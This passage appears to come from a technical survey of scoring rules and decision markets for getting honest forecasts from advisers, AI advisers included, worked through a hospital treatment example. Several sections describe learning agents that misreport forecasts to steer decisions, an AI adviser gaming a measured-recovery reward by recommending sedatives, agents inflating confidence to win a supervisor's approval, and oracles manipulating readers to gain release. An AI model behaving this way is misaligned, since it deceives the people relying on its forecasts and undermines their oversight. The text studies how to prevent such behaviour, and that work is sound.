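They therefore propose starting from the budget. For each action, the principal divides the most it could owe the traders, before any multiplication, by its budget. The result is the smallest chance it can afford to give that action. If these chances add up to more than 1, the budget is too small. Otherwise, any leftover probability goes to the best action. Suppose the hospital's market opens at 0.5 for both treatments and closes at 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Before multiplication, the most the hospital could owe on B is 0.1875, which it owes if B fails. It needs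 a budget of 3.75 to lower B's chance of being chosen to 5%, and 18.75 to lower it to 1%, although the average payment is the same in both cases.

### Trading securities instead of scores

Most people who have used a prediction market have traded contracts rather than submitted probabilities for scoring. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design contracts that give the same expected payoff as the scoring version. A contract on "B works" pays only if the hospital gives B and B works. The payout is $1 divided by the probability that the hospital gives B, so if that probability is 5%, the contract pays $20. If B has a 25% chance of working, the contract is worth 0.05 × 0.25 × $20 = $0.25 on average, which matches B's chance of success. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that, for contracts of this type, this is the payout that makes the expected payoff equal to that of the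 scoring version.

The two versions distribute the risk differently. Under the scoring rule, a trader whose action the principal doesn't take gets nothing and owes nothing. The buyer of a contract on B loses the whole purchase price in the 95% of cases where the patient gets A, but can never lose more than that. In Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example, a trader facing a logarithmic score moves one action's forecast from 0.5 to 0.88 and the other action's from 0.5 to 0.27. If the principal takes the first action 95% of the time, the worst cases come to:

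| Version | Trader's worst loss | Market creator's worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Securities | 2.1 | 17.9 |

So the market creator, rather than the trader, has to cover a rare, large loss. No deposit the creator fixes in advance is certain to be enough, because traders can buy any number of contracts on an action that the principal then happens to take. If traders instead sell contracts to the creator, the creator's liability has a known limit and the traders carry the open-ended risk.

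A third party can also take on this risk. Buying one contract on every possible result of B costs $1 and doesn't move the forecast. Together, the contracts are a lottery ticket that pays $20 with probability 5%. An insurer can sell such tickets and absorb the swings without expressing any view about the treatments. Wang (2020) had already outlined this arrangement in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*. The insurance makes small probabilities more affordable for the market creator, but somebody still has to be able to pay when the rare action is chosen.

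### Learning from the divided score

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tests in simulation whether software agents can learn to forecast honestly from such a score. The principal chooses between two urns and wants a "red" one, in which two thirds of the balls are red, rather than a "blue" one, in which one third are. Each agent privately draws one ball from one of the urns, sees the previous agent's forecasts for both, and reports its own. The principal picks the urn with the higher final forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It then pays each agent the amount by which its forecast for the chosen urn improved the logarithmic score over the previous forecast, divided by the probability of picking that urn.

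The agents start with random weights and adjust them to earn more. With 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, the final forecasts came very close to those of an ideal observer who had seen every ball, and were about as accurate as a single agent's forecasts when it received all the balls. As the number of balls grew, the single agent needed more training to bring its error below 0.005, but the groups did not. The principal still earned less than it would have by always choosing the better urn, because of the 10% it spent on testing.

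Wang and Pfeiffer then had the principal always pick the urn with the higher forecast. Most agents working alone still learned to report accurately, even though lying would have paid more. Some learned to understate their forecast for the other urn after drawing a red ball, so that the principal would pick the urn they knew something about. None learned to do the same after a blue ball. There, the lie has to be much larger to change the decision, and smaller lies only lose money, so an agent that improves by small steps doesn't find it.

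Under the deterministic rule, with three agents forecasting in sequence, the first learned to exaggerate both urns' chances, the other two corrected the exaggeration, and the first received most of the reward. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under the randomised rule. But each agent had only twelve adjustable weights and missed lies that a more capable optimiser could find. The accuracy came from the limits of the learning method, and the score did not guarantee it.

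### Other advisers instead of dice

A lender can't easily make loans at random to people it expects to default. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) describes a way to avoid random lending for small loans in developing countries, where neighbours often know who will repay. Several neighbours report each borrower's chance of repayment without seeing each other's reports. The lender combines the reports and makes the loan if the result is above a fixed threshold.

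For each neighbour, the lender works out the lowest report that would have led to the loan, given the other neighbours' reports. If it makes the loan, it pays the neighbour according to a score that an honest neighbour expects to be zero at this threshold and positive above it. If it doesn't, it pays nothing. A neighbour would therefore expect to lose by pushing through a loan to a borrower they think is below the threshold, and to miss out on a gain by blocking a loan to one they think is above it.

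This makes honesty at least as good as lying. To make it strictly better, York and colleagues need a condition they call a "grain of no veto", which requires some chance that the others' reports are favourable enough for the loan to go ahead even if this neighbour reports zero. Then any report might be tested, and the neighbour's uncertainty about the others replaces deliberate randomisation. The result is compatible with the impossibility proof because it requires honesty to be best only on average over what the others might say, while the proof requires it to be best whatever the final forecast turns out to be.

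The method requires that no neighbour's opinion carry too much weight. If the lender uses a weighted average and a threshold of 0.9, it needs at least 11 neighbours. The method also fails when the lender has to choose between borrowers, which is the hospital's situation. In one example with a single loan, a neighbour believes that the first borrower will repay with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.85. If everyone reports honestly, the loan goes to the first borrower and the neighbour expects to earn 0.07. By reporting zero for the first borrower, the neighbour can shift the loan to the second and expect to earn 0.17.

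York and colleagues fix this with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment rule from auction theory. Each neighbour earns a fixed amount for every loan the borrower repays, and pays a charge equal to whatever their report cost the others by changing who got the loans. Honest reporting is then strictly best, provided that no neighbour has too much weight and the others could hold any beliefs. The second condition would be hard to meet with copies of one AI model reading the same patient's records, because each copy could predict what the others would report, leaving no uncertainty to take the place of randomisation.

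### Actions too bad to risk

The most serious objection to randomising is that decision makers will not carry out a choice they expect to be bad. A project manager who uses a decision market to choose between two developers has to be willing to hire the slower one, and Chen and colleagues, who invented the method, concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". The objection is stronger when the worst action kills someone, since a hospital that has just learned that a treatment is probably fatal will not give it to one patient in twenty.

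Its force depends on the options available. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The organisers repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 others chosen at random. They had promised in their *Invitation to Decision Markets* (2021) that every study had "a positive probability of being selected", and a study in the middle of the price range had about a 12% chance. In the top group 83% replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom group. The prices were clearly informative, although without a comparison market we can't attribute that to the random draws. The draws also carried little risk, because a badly chosen replication can at worst waste some money.

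The hospital could give a dangerous treatment a tiny chance of being chosen. At one in a million, the expected harm may be tolerable, but the multiplier would be a million. Among a thousand patients, there would be only a 0.1% chance that any received the treatment, so in practice the hospital would never test the forecast.

The hospital could also bluff, since the adviser only has to believe in the draw. This might work once on a human consultant, but it wouldn't work on a system that learns from its scores. If the hospital announces a 5% draw but always gives the favourite, the honest report scores −0.26 on average and the lie about A scores −0.20, so training would favour the lie.

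A more promising answer is for the hospital to exclude the dangerous treatments before asking for forecasts, and to randomise among the rest. The adviser then has no incentive to be honest about the excluded treatments, but the hospital isn't using those forecasts. The hospital must know which treatments are dangerous without the adviser's help. If it instead uses the forecasts to exclude any treatment with a reported chance below 0.1, the adviser again has an incentive to tell the original lie. If the adviser reports 0.05 for A, the hospital never gives A, and the adviser's expected score is −0.1875 instead of −0.4375.

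The hospital could fix this by adapting the lender's score. For each treatment that stays on the list, it would pay for how much the adviser's forecast improves on a forecast of 0.1, again divided by the chance of giving that treatment. It would pay nothing for an excluded treatment. An honest adviser then expects (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16 from A and (0.25 − 0.1)² = 0.0225 from B, and would lose the 0.16 by getting A excluded. If a treatment's true chance is below 0.1, any forecast that keeps it on the list is further from the truth than 0.1 is, so the adviser expects to lose by keeping it on.

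As long as the adviser has no stake in the decision beyond its score, this protects patients from treatments the adviser knows to be bad, but not from its mistakes. If the adviser sincerely but wrongly puts A below 0.1, no patient receives A, and the hospital never collects the results that would correct the forecast.

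## Paying the adviser by results

The hospital randomises so that the adviser gains nothing by steering the doctor. It could instead reward the adviser when the patient recovers. The label would still depend on the advice, but the adviser and the hospital would benefit from the same outcome, and the doctor could give the better treatment every time.

The simplest scheme pays the adviser 1 for each patient who recovers and nothing otherwise. The adviser then earns 0.5 on average if the doctor gives A and 0.25 if the doctor gives B, so it has an incentive to get A chosen. But it has no incentive to report accurate probabilities. Under the max rule, reports of 0.99 and 0.98 earn as much as the honest 0.5 and 0.25, because both pairs lead the doctor to give A. Boeken and colleagues call this a utility score, since it pays the adviser whatever the outcome is worth to the principal. The reports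 that earn the most are the ones that lead to the best results, however the doctor turns forecasts into actions.

### A score that also elicits the forecast

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule elicits the best treatment and its chance of success together. We can derive it from what they proved about the max rule, which is that an honest adviser's expected score, h(p), must be strictly convex and must rise with the chance of success. The function p² meets both conditions. To turn it into a score, draw the tangent to the curve at the reported forecast f, which is the line 2fx − f². Its height at x = 1 is the payment for a success, and its height at x = 0 is the payment for a failure:

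- success: 2f − f², which equals 1 − (1 − f)²
- failure: −f²

The Brier score is −(1 − f)² for a success and −f² for a failure, so the new rule is the Brier score plus 1 for each success. Its expected value is p² − (f − p)². An honest adviser expects 0.25 if the patient gets A and 0.0625 if the patient gets B.

| Report for A | Report for B | Treatment given | Expected Brier score | Expected bonus | Total |
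|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | −0.2551 | 0.25 | −0.0051 |

The lie about A still improves the Brier score by 0.0625, but it now costs the adviser 0.25 in bonuses. A bonus of 1 is enough in every case, though a smaller one would sometimes work. If the treatments work with probabilities a and b, steering the choice to the worse one improves the Brier score by (a − b)(1 − a − b), so the bonus has to be larger than 1 − a − b. That threshold is 0.25 in this example, but 0.97 for two treatments that work 2% and 1% of the time.

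The payment rule depends on the doctor following the max rule. The cautious doctor from earlier switches from A to B only if the forecast for B is at least 0.4 and the forecast for A is at most 0.4. For a patient whose chance of success is 0.25 with A and 0.35 with B, honest forecasts lead the doctor to choose A, and the adviser's expected payment is 0.0625. If the adviser exaggerates B's chances to 0.4, the doctor chooses B and the expected payment rises to 0.12. The lie raises the patient's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.35, but it leaves the hospital with a wrong forecast.

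### Shares in the outcome

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which scores make it best for an adviser to recommend the right action and forecast its result honestly. They find that, apart from degenerate cases, all such scores amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project. A share pays 1 for every unit of value the principal obtains, and its price can't depend on the action chosen.

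Under the asymmetric rule, the hospital sells shares that each pay 1 if the patient recovers. The price starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching 0.5 after one share and 1 after two. If the patient gets A, a share is worth 0.5, so the adviser buys one share for a total of 0.25 and expects a profit of 0.25. If the patient gets B, the adviser buys half a share for 0.0625 and expects a profit of 0.0625. The hospital can infer the adviser's forecast from how many shares it buys, and owning shares gives the adviser a stake in the patient's recovery.

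Paying by results elicits much less than a full forecast when there are more than two outcomes. With only two, the chance of recovery is the full forecast. But suppose a full recovery is worth 1, a partial recovery 0.5 and no recovery 0. One treatment always gives a partial recovery. Another gives a full recovery half the time and none otherwise. Both are worth 0.5 on average, so a payment scheme that keeps the adviser honest must give it the same expected pay for recommending either. If the adviser expected more for the first treatment, it would still recommend it when the second was slightly better, with a 51% chance of a full recovery.

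By the same argument, an even mixture of the two treatments, which is also worth 0.5, must earn the same expected score as either one. But if a score strictly rewards honesty about the whole forecast, its expected value is strictly convex, so the mixture must earn less than the two treatments do on average. No score can meet both requirements. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 3.1 generalizes this result. The principal can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected value, but not about anything else in its outcome distribution, such as how variable the results are or how likely a particular side effect is.

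When there are several advisers, the same limits apply to each one, provided that the others' reports leave open what that adviser might believe. No adviser may profit when the project fails, so none can bet against it. Even an adviser with nothing new to contribute has to be paid, whereas a prediction-market trader who agrees with the market price expects to earn nothing.

The limits no longer apply if one adviser's recommendation determines the action. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an adviser who knows the best action names it, and the principal takes that action and pays the adviser in proportion to the result. A second adviser forecasts the action's consequences and receives a Brier score. Because the second adviser can't change the action, its label is action-neutral, and the principal can ask it about every side effect.

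### How large a share

The theory so far assumes the adviser already has its information, so the shares can be tiny. A consultant who has to do research first needs a share large enough to make the work worthwhile. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the best contract when the principal knows neither what the research would cost nor what it could reveal. They judge a contract by its regret, the gap between what the principal ends up with and what it could have had by ordering the right research and paying only what that research cost.

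Suppose good market research would add $100,000 to a company's expected profit, and the company offers the consultant half of the gain. If the research costs the consultant nothing, the company has paid $50,000 more than it needed to. If the research costs just over $50,000, the consultant doesn't do it, and the company misses out on a net gain of almost $50,000. A larger share would increase the first loss and a smaller share would increase the second, so half is the best compromise.

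With n consultants, the best contract pays each 1/(n + 1) of the profit, and the regret can be as high as n/(n + 1) of the expected profit under the ideal arrangement (two thirds for two consultants). No other payment scheme guarantees lower regret, even if it also scores forecasts, and randomising the decision doesn't help. A proportional share also means sharing losses, which rules it out for consultants with limited liability unless the company can always walk away from a bad project.

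These bounds matter less for an AI adviser, whose developer pays it in training reward and gives up no profit.

### Adding a small accuracy score

Boeken and colleagues show in their Theorem 4 that the principal can get the full forecast for the chosen action if the expected values of any two actions differ by more than a known amount, Δ. The principal pays the adviser the utility score plus Δ times a strictly proper score, with both scores scaled between 0 and 1. An adviser who switches to a worse action then loses more than Δ in expected utility and can gain at most Δ from the proper score.

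The chances of recovery under A and B differ by 0.25, so the hospital could set Δ to 0.2 and pay the adviser 1 for a recovery plus 0.2 × (1 − (f − y)²). An honest adviser earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average. One that lies to get B chosen earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125. One that gets A chosen but puts the chance of recovery at 0.9 earns 0.618, so exaggerating the forecast also lowers its pay.

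This is compatible with Theorem 3.1, which covers options of nearly equal value, because it relies on a known gap. In the example with partial recoveries, the gamble with a 51% chance of success is better than the steady treatment by only 0.01. If the hospital kept Δ at 0.2 and used a three-outcome Brier score, an honest adviser would expect 0.66 from the gamble and 0.70 from the steady treatment, and would wrongly recommend the steady treatment. To prevent this, the hospital would have to set Δ below 0.01. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might safely assume a gap for a "high-risk, high-reward" action such as a risky operation, but a hospital often asks for advice because it doesn't know how far apart its options are.

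A small Δ also makes errors hard to detect. With Δ at 0.2, an adviser that reports 0.6 for A instead of 0.5 loses only 0.002 per patient, while the payment for recovery differs by 1 between a patient who recovers and one who doesn't. If the hospital compared two advisers on separate groups of patients, each group would need about 520,000 patients for the 0.002 difference to be twice its standard error. Under the plain Brier score, 400 per group would be enough. The hospital can avoid the problem by scoring both advisers' forecasts on the same patients, because the payment for recovery is then the same for both and cancels out.

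### Advisers with a stake of their own

An adviser may have its own interest in the decision, apart from any payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The choice of venue doesn't affect the weather, so the forecaster's interest in the hall is the only problem.

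Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 0.4, the forecaster gains 0.1 from that booking, and the true chance is 0.3. Raising the forecast to just over 0.4 worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by about 0.01 but secures the gain of 0.1. Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule that deducts 0.1 from the score whenever the mayor books the hall. The deduction cancels the forecaster's gain, leaving the ordinary Brier score. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule is a proper score minus the adviser's own benefit from the decision taken.

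The forecaster might prefer to say nothing and hope for the hall. The mayor can prevent this by adding a fixed fee, which doesn't change the incentive to be honest. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score can be as low as −0.25, so a fee of 0.35 guarantees that the forecaster expects at least 0.1 from taking part. Boutilier advises choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are already close to the principal's.

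The mayor also has to know the size of the stake. If it is 0.11 but the mayor deducts only 0.1, the forecaster still gains 0.01 from getting the hall booked, which makes it worth shifting the forecast by at most 0.1. The forecaster then lies only when the true chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.4, where the mayor has little to lose from the wrong venue. Boutilier proves general bounds of this kind and suggests a score that penalizes errors most heavily near the probabilities where the decision changes.

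The hospital can combine the two methods. If the adviser belongs to the maker of B and gains 0.3 from each use of it, steering the doctor to B under the asymmetric rule earns 0.3625, compared with 0.25 for honesty. The hospital can restore the original incentives by deducting 0.3 whenever the doctor gives B.

AI developers can create such a stake themselves. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that reports how confident it is in an action and may go ahead only if a supervisor approves. It earns reward both for calibrated confidence and for the tasks it gets to carry out. If the supervisor requires a confidence of 0.9 and the agent's true chance of success is 0.7, claiming 0.9 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04. The agent does better by inflating its confidence whenever the reward from being approved outweighs that penalty.

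In Lovén and colleagues' model, the reward for an approved task is never negative, so the agent always gains from approval. Basing the reward on results would remove the conflict. Suppose an approved action earned 0.1 if it succeeded and −0.9 if it failed. If p is the true chance of success, the agent's expected reward would be p − 0.9, which is positive only when p is above the supervisor's threshold of 0.9. With a 0.7 chance of success, the agent would expect to lose 0.2 if approved.

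### Deciding what counts as a good result

Unlike a symmetric score, payment by results requires the principal to put a value on every outcome. This is difficult, and Hudson also objects that the method can fail when an outcome changes the principal's values or ability to report them honestly.

One reply is that the principal has to rank the options anyway to choose between them. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as recovered if they go home within a month. Treatment B masks symptoms, so 60% of its patients go home, though only 25% are well. With treatment A, 50% go home and all of them are well. If the doctor picks the treatment with the higher forecast chance of going home, an honest adviser's forecasts lead to B under any scoring rule, because the problem is how the hospital measures recovery.

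This reply works only if the doctor's ranking matches the one implied by the payment. A more careful doctor would also ask how many patients will be readmitted, and would choose A after hearing the answer. An adviser that earns 1 for each patient who goes home loses 0.1 on average when the doctor switches to A, so it does better by understating readmissions, which an adviser with no stake in the decision has no reason to do. The paid adviser has the same kind of reason to mislead the doctor about anything else the doctor cares about that the payment leaves out.

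Instead of writing down a formula, the hospital could have the doctor rate each result afterwards and use that rating as the adviser's score. Judging one actual result is easier than comparing two long lists of possible results and their probabilities. But the adviser could then raise its score by recommending anything that raises the rating, including a sedative that leaves patients too drowsy to complain.

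This is a particular concern for an AI adviser that a developer trains on measured results. Training even an oracle, which only answers questions, to maximise recoveries gives it a goal in the world, with the doctor carrying out the actions. If the sedative raises the measured recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8, an adviser that recommends it and correctly forecasts 0.8 scores 0.64 under the asymmetric rule instead of 0.25. The hospital would see accurate forecasts and rising recoveries, and training would reinforce the advice. The hospital could instead reward survival after five years, which is much harder to inflate, but each label would then take five years to arrive.

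## Scoring on proxies and on cases where the advice was not read

With both randomised decisions and payment by results, the hospital grades the adviser on a result that its advice helped bring about. The hospital could instead grade it on something the advice can't change. One option is a proxy, a quantity that correlates with a treatment's result and can be observed whichever treatment the hospital gives. Another is the real result, but only for patients whose doctors never saw the forecast.

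### Forecasting a test

Suppose the hospital takes a tissue sample from each patient at admission and tries both treatments on it in the laboratory. The test for a treatment comes back positive two times in three if that treatment would work for the patient, and one time in three if it wouldn't. The adviser forecasts both test results before it can see them. If a treatment works with probability q, its test is positive with probability

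(2/3) × q + (1/3) × (1 − q) = (1 + q)/3.

An honest adviser therefore reports 0.5 for A's test and 0.417 for B's. The hospital reverses the formula by multiplying each forecast by 3 and subtracting 1, which recovers the chances of success, 0.5 and 0.25. It gives the patient treatment A and uses the Brier score to grade the adviser on both tests.

| Chances implied for A and B | Forecasts for the two tests | Treatment given | Expected total score |
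|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.500 and 0.417 | A | −0.493 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.400 and 0.417 | B | −0.503 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.500 and 0.503 | B | −0.501 |

To get B chosen, the adviser has to misstate its forecast for at least one test, and the laboratory checks both forecasts. The choice of treatment doesn't affect either test result, so steering the doctor doesn't improve the adviser's score. The hospital can then give every patient the treatment with the best prospects, without draws or multipliers. The hospital will get the test results anyway, but the forecasts also reveal what the adviser has learned about the treatments from the patient's records.

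If the hospital prefers a direct forecast of success, it can use a surrogate scoring rule. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes these rules, which score forecasts against a noisy label with known error rates. For this test, the adviser's score after a positive result is twice the Brier score for a success minus the Brier score for a failure. After a negative result, it is twice the score for a failure minus the score for a success. The test's errors then cancel on average, so the adviser's expected score is the same as if the hospital had seen whether the treatment would work. The corrected score here is nine times the Brier score for the test forecast, plus a constant, so both methods give the adviser the same incentives.

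*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring groups of advisers on a proxy. The principal has a private signal about one of the actions. The advisers take turns forecasting that signal, and each earns the amount by which their forecast improves the score, as in a decision market.

Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example has two advisers and two actions. Each action has an even chance of being good, and every signal is right two times in three. The first adviser sees a favourable signal about action 1, and the second sees a favourable signal about action 2. The first adviser believes that action 1 is good with probability 2/3, so the principal's signal about it should be favourable with probability (1 + 2/3)/3 = 5/9, or 0.56. The table mistakenly gives 0.67, which is the chance that the action is good. If the principal's signal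 is about action 1, moving the forecast from 0.5 to 5/9 earns the adviser 0.003 on average under the Brier score, while moving it to 0.67 loses 0.009, so an adviser would do better to leave the forecast at 0.5 than to report the table's number.

With the corrected numbers, both actions end at 5/9, which the principal converts to a 2/3 chance of being good. The principal's own signal about action 1 is unfavourable, which brings action 1 back down to one half. The principal takes action 2, which is the right choice in the example. The first adviser loses 0.059 this time, although it was honest. The second gets nothing, because the principal has no signal about action 2.

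Wang and Pfeiffer simulated this arrangement with three learning agents, two actions and signals of the same quality. The agents learned as they did in the urn simulation, while the principal learned from the results of its own choices how to combine the last forecast with its signal. After about 5 million rounds, the agents' error had levelled off and the principal's choices succeeded as often as those of a Bayesian calculation that used every signal. The principal chose partly at random while it was learning, but the agents' incentives don't require this. A principal that already knows how the signals relate to the results can take the best action every time.

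### Obtaining a signal

If the principal has no signal of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying one adviser a share of the results, as in the previous section, to supply one. That adviser earns most when the decision is good, so it reports its private signal truthfully, and the others forecast what it will report. The principal needs to share its results with only one adviser, however many forecasts it collects. That adviser must not make forecasts or talk to the forecasters. Its incentive to tell the truth also depends on how much its report can affect the decision. If twenty other forecasts all support treatment A, one more signal won't change the choice, and the adviser loses nothing by making its signal up.

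The principal can't pay the share until it knows the result, which may take years. Peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people for reports that match or help to predict other people's reports, avoids the wait. It suits questions where nobody can look up the truth, such as restaurant reviews. In Wang and Pfeiffer's version, two advisers each announce a signal about the same action and earn a reward for agreeing. To stop them from always saying "favourable", the principal deducts the rate at which their announcements agree across unrelated tasks. When the signals are right two times in three, honest advisers agree 5/9 of the time on the same action and half the time on unrelated ones, so they earn 1/18 on average. Two advisers who always say "favourable" earn nothing. But two who reverse their signals also earn 1/18, because reversed signals agree as often as honest ones. The principal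 therefore has to keep the advisers from colluding.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second model is to give a certain answer, both before and after reading a third model's answer to the same question. The third model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that estimate. In the example above, an honest signal raises the expert's estimate of a matching signal from 1/2 to 5/9 and scores 0.006 on average. A reversed signal scores −0.019 on average if the expert assumes honesty. They show that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. If their priors differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the pool of models is large and varied.

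In their main experiment, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the loss. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than direct judgements from a model with 7 billion. However, the conditions were favourable, because only one of the four models supplying the answers was instructed to deceive, which made the truth the easiest thing to agree on. The theorems don't cover models that collude, and the questions came from subjects such as mathematics and law, where the advice can't change the answer.

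### Other forecasts as the proxy

A proxy can also be a probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, score a forecast by its squared distance from another estimate of the same chance. If that estimate has average m and variance v, the expected squared distance from a report f is

(f − m)² + v.

The report doesn't affect v, so the best report is m, and the score is strictly proper exactly when m equals the true probability. For treatment A, where the true probability is 0.5, an estimate that is 0.3 half the time and 0.7 the other half would work because it averages 0.5, even though it is never right. An estimate that is always 0.55 is closer to the truth but would make 0.55 the adviser's best report.

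As a proxy for the outcome, Witkowski and colleagues average many people's forecasts and push the average away from one half, so that 0.7 becomes 0.84. They do this because people with separate evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. They tested the proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. With 30 questions, the proxy score picked the better of two forecasters with an estimated probability of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for a score based on actual outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, presumably because single outcomes are erratic.

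The hospital could score an adviser in this way against other advisers' forecasts for A and B, which exist whichever treatment the doctor gives. But this would reward the adviser for predicting the others' forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, explains that honest reports score best if every respondent considers the combined forecast a better estimate than their own. The method therefore fails when advice is most valuable, which is when an adviser has information the others lack. For example, if only one adviser has detected that the patient is allergic to A and that A will fail, it will still expect the others to forecast 0.5 for A and will score best by reporting 0.5 too.

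How far to push the average forecast depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Copies of one AI model that read the same records share all of it, so the right proxy is their plain average. Scoring against that average measures only whether the copies agree with one another.

The adviser must also be unable to look up the proxy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, grades unresolved questions against a human crowd's forecasts. Many of those forecasts are on public prediction markets, so a model can get a good grade by copying them.

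### Grades that arrive before the outcome

AI developers have recently looked for substitute labels mainly because real outcomes take a long time to arrive. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecaster with 35 billion parameters without using any outcomes. Another language model graded each stage of its research on the quality of the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes, and gave −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. On 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, this training reduced the Brier loss from 0.192 to 0.151, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5.5. On 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the loss was 0.147, worse than the market's 0.134. The gain also depended on two other features of the method. The forecaster had learned from example sessions to summarise its findings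 at intervals and clear its working memory, and it received a separate grade for each stage rather than one for the whole session. Without these features, the same training algorithm ended at 0.197 on ForecastBench, against 0.198 for the untrained model. A second algorithm scored about the same without them (0.179) as with them (0.176).

An adviser can't raise a grade for its research by steering the doctor, because the grade doesn't depend on which treatment the doctor gives. It can still raise the grade with reasoning that merely looks sound, because the grade depends directly on what the adviser writes. For the same reason, the grade isn't action-neutral in Della Penna's sense. Real outcomes remain a good label for public events that a model's forecast won't affect. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on such outcomes forecast better than a 235-billion-parameter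 model without that training.

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes a forecaster that returns to an open question several times, compares new evidence with its earlier forecasts, and revises its working instructions before the answer is known. But in the hospital case, any evidence that arrives after the doctor acts already depends on the treatment. A two-week scan is available sooner than five-year survival, but an adviser graded on the scan can still steer the doctor towards the treatment whose scan result is easier to predict.

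An early outcome is action-neutral only if it occurs before the decision can affect it. The Covid forecasters that Boeken and colleagues mention relied on this by forecasting only a short time ahead. Such forecasts help a hospital plan next week's beds, but they don't show what an intervention would achieve.

### When the proxy and the result come apart

A weak proxy reduces the penalty for lying. With the tissue test, the lie about A worsens the adviser's score by 0.01, compared with 0.09 when the hospital randomised and scored real results. The hospital needs about 940 patients per group to tell the lying adviser from an honest one on separate groups, by the same standard as before, if the two tests are independent. That is still fewer than the 2,700 it needed with a 5% draw, and no patient gets the worse treatment for the sake of the score. If the test were right only 55% of the time,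 the lie would worsen the score by 0.0009 and each group would need about 10,600 patients.

A more serious problem is that the adviser may know something about the treatment that the proxy doesn't measure. Suppose the records show that the patient can't tolerate A for more than a few days, which reduces its chance of success to 0.1. The tissue sample will respond as before, so the honest forecast for A's test is still 0.5. The hospital reads this as a 50% chance of success and gives A instead of B, even though the adviser has answered every question truthfully. Wang and Pfeiffer exclude this case by assuming that all the signals are independent readings of whether the action is good.

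The link between test results and outcomes can also weaken once decisions depend on the test. If hospitals choose treatments by their forecast test results, manufacturers will favour drugs that do well on tissue samples. Suppose that, as a result, the test is positive in 60% of cases where the treatment would fail, up from 33%. B still works for one patient in four, but its test is now positive with probability 0.617. The adviser honestly reports this figure, and the hospital's old formula converts it to an 85% chance of success. Della Penna cites economists' work on performance measures, which predicts that agents will pursue the measure at the expense of the objective.

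In this case the hospital would discover the mistake, because it would start giving B and see it fail. But if the test began to understate a treatment's chances, doctors would stop giving that treatment, and the hospital might never discover the mistake because it would have no results with which to correct the formula.

### Hiding some of the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is scored on real results. Usually, people read its answer, and it receives a reward of zero whatever it wrote. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system withholds the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Let E be the event that nobody reads the answer, and let I be 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. For an answer f and an outcome y, the reward is I × S(f, y), where S is a proper score, and its expected value is

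P(E) × (expected value of S(f, y) given E).

An answer that nobody has read can't have influenced y, so the classical theory applies and the best answer is the expected value of y given E. The oracle also gains nothing from a manipulative answer, such as one that persuades the reader to release it from its restrictions, because the answers people read don't affect its reward. This assumes that the oracle can't influence the automatic system or tell in advance which answers people will read. If it could tell, it would have no incentive to make those answers accurate.

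Any proper score will do. Armstrong and O'Rourke derive one, 2fy − f², which is the score that gave the adviser shares in the patient's recovery in the previous section. Here it creates no incentive to bring about recovery, because the adviser can't influence a patient whose doctor hasn't read the forecast.

Suppose the hospital hides the forecasts for 5% of patients, and doctors without a forecast give half of their patients A and half B, regardless of their condition. The hospital applies the Brier score to the forecast for the treatment each patient gets. For these patients, an honest adviser averages −0.219. Reporting 0.2 for A lowers the average to −0.264, and reporting 0.51 for B lowers it to −0.253. These averages are half the totals from the randomised scheme, and the hospital doesn't have to divide the scores by anything, because the report no longer affects which treatment these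 patients get.

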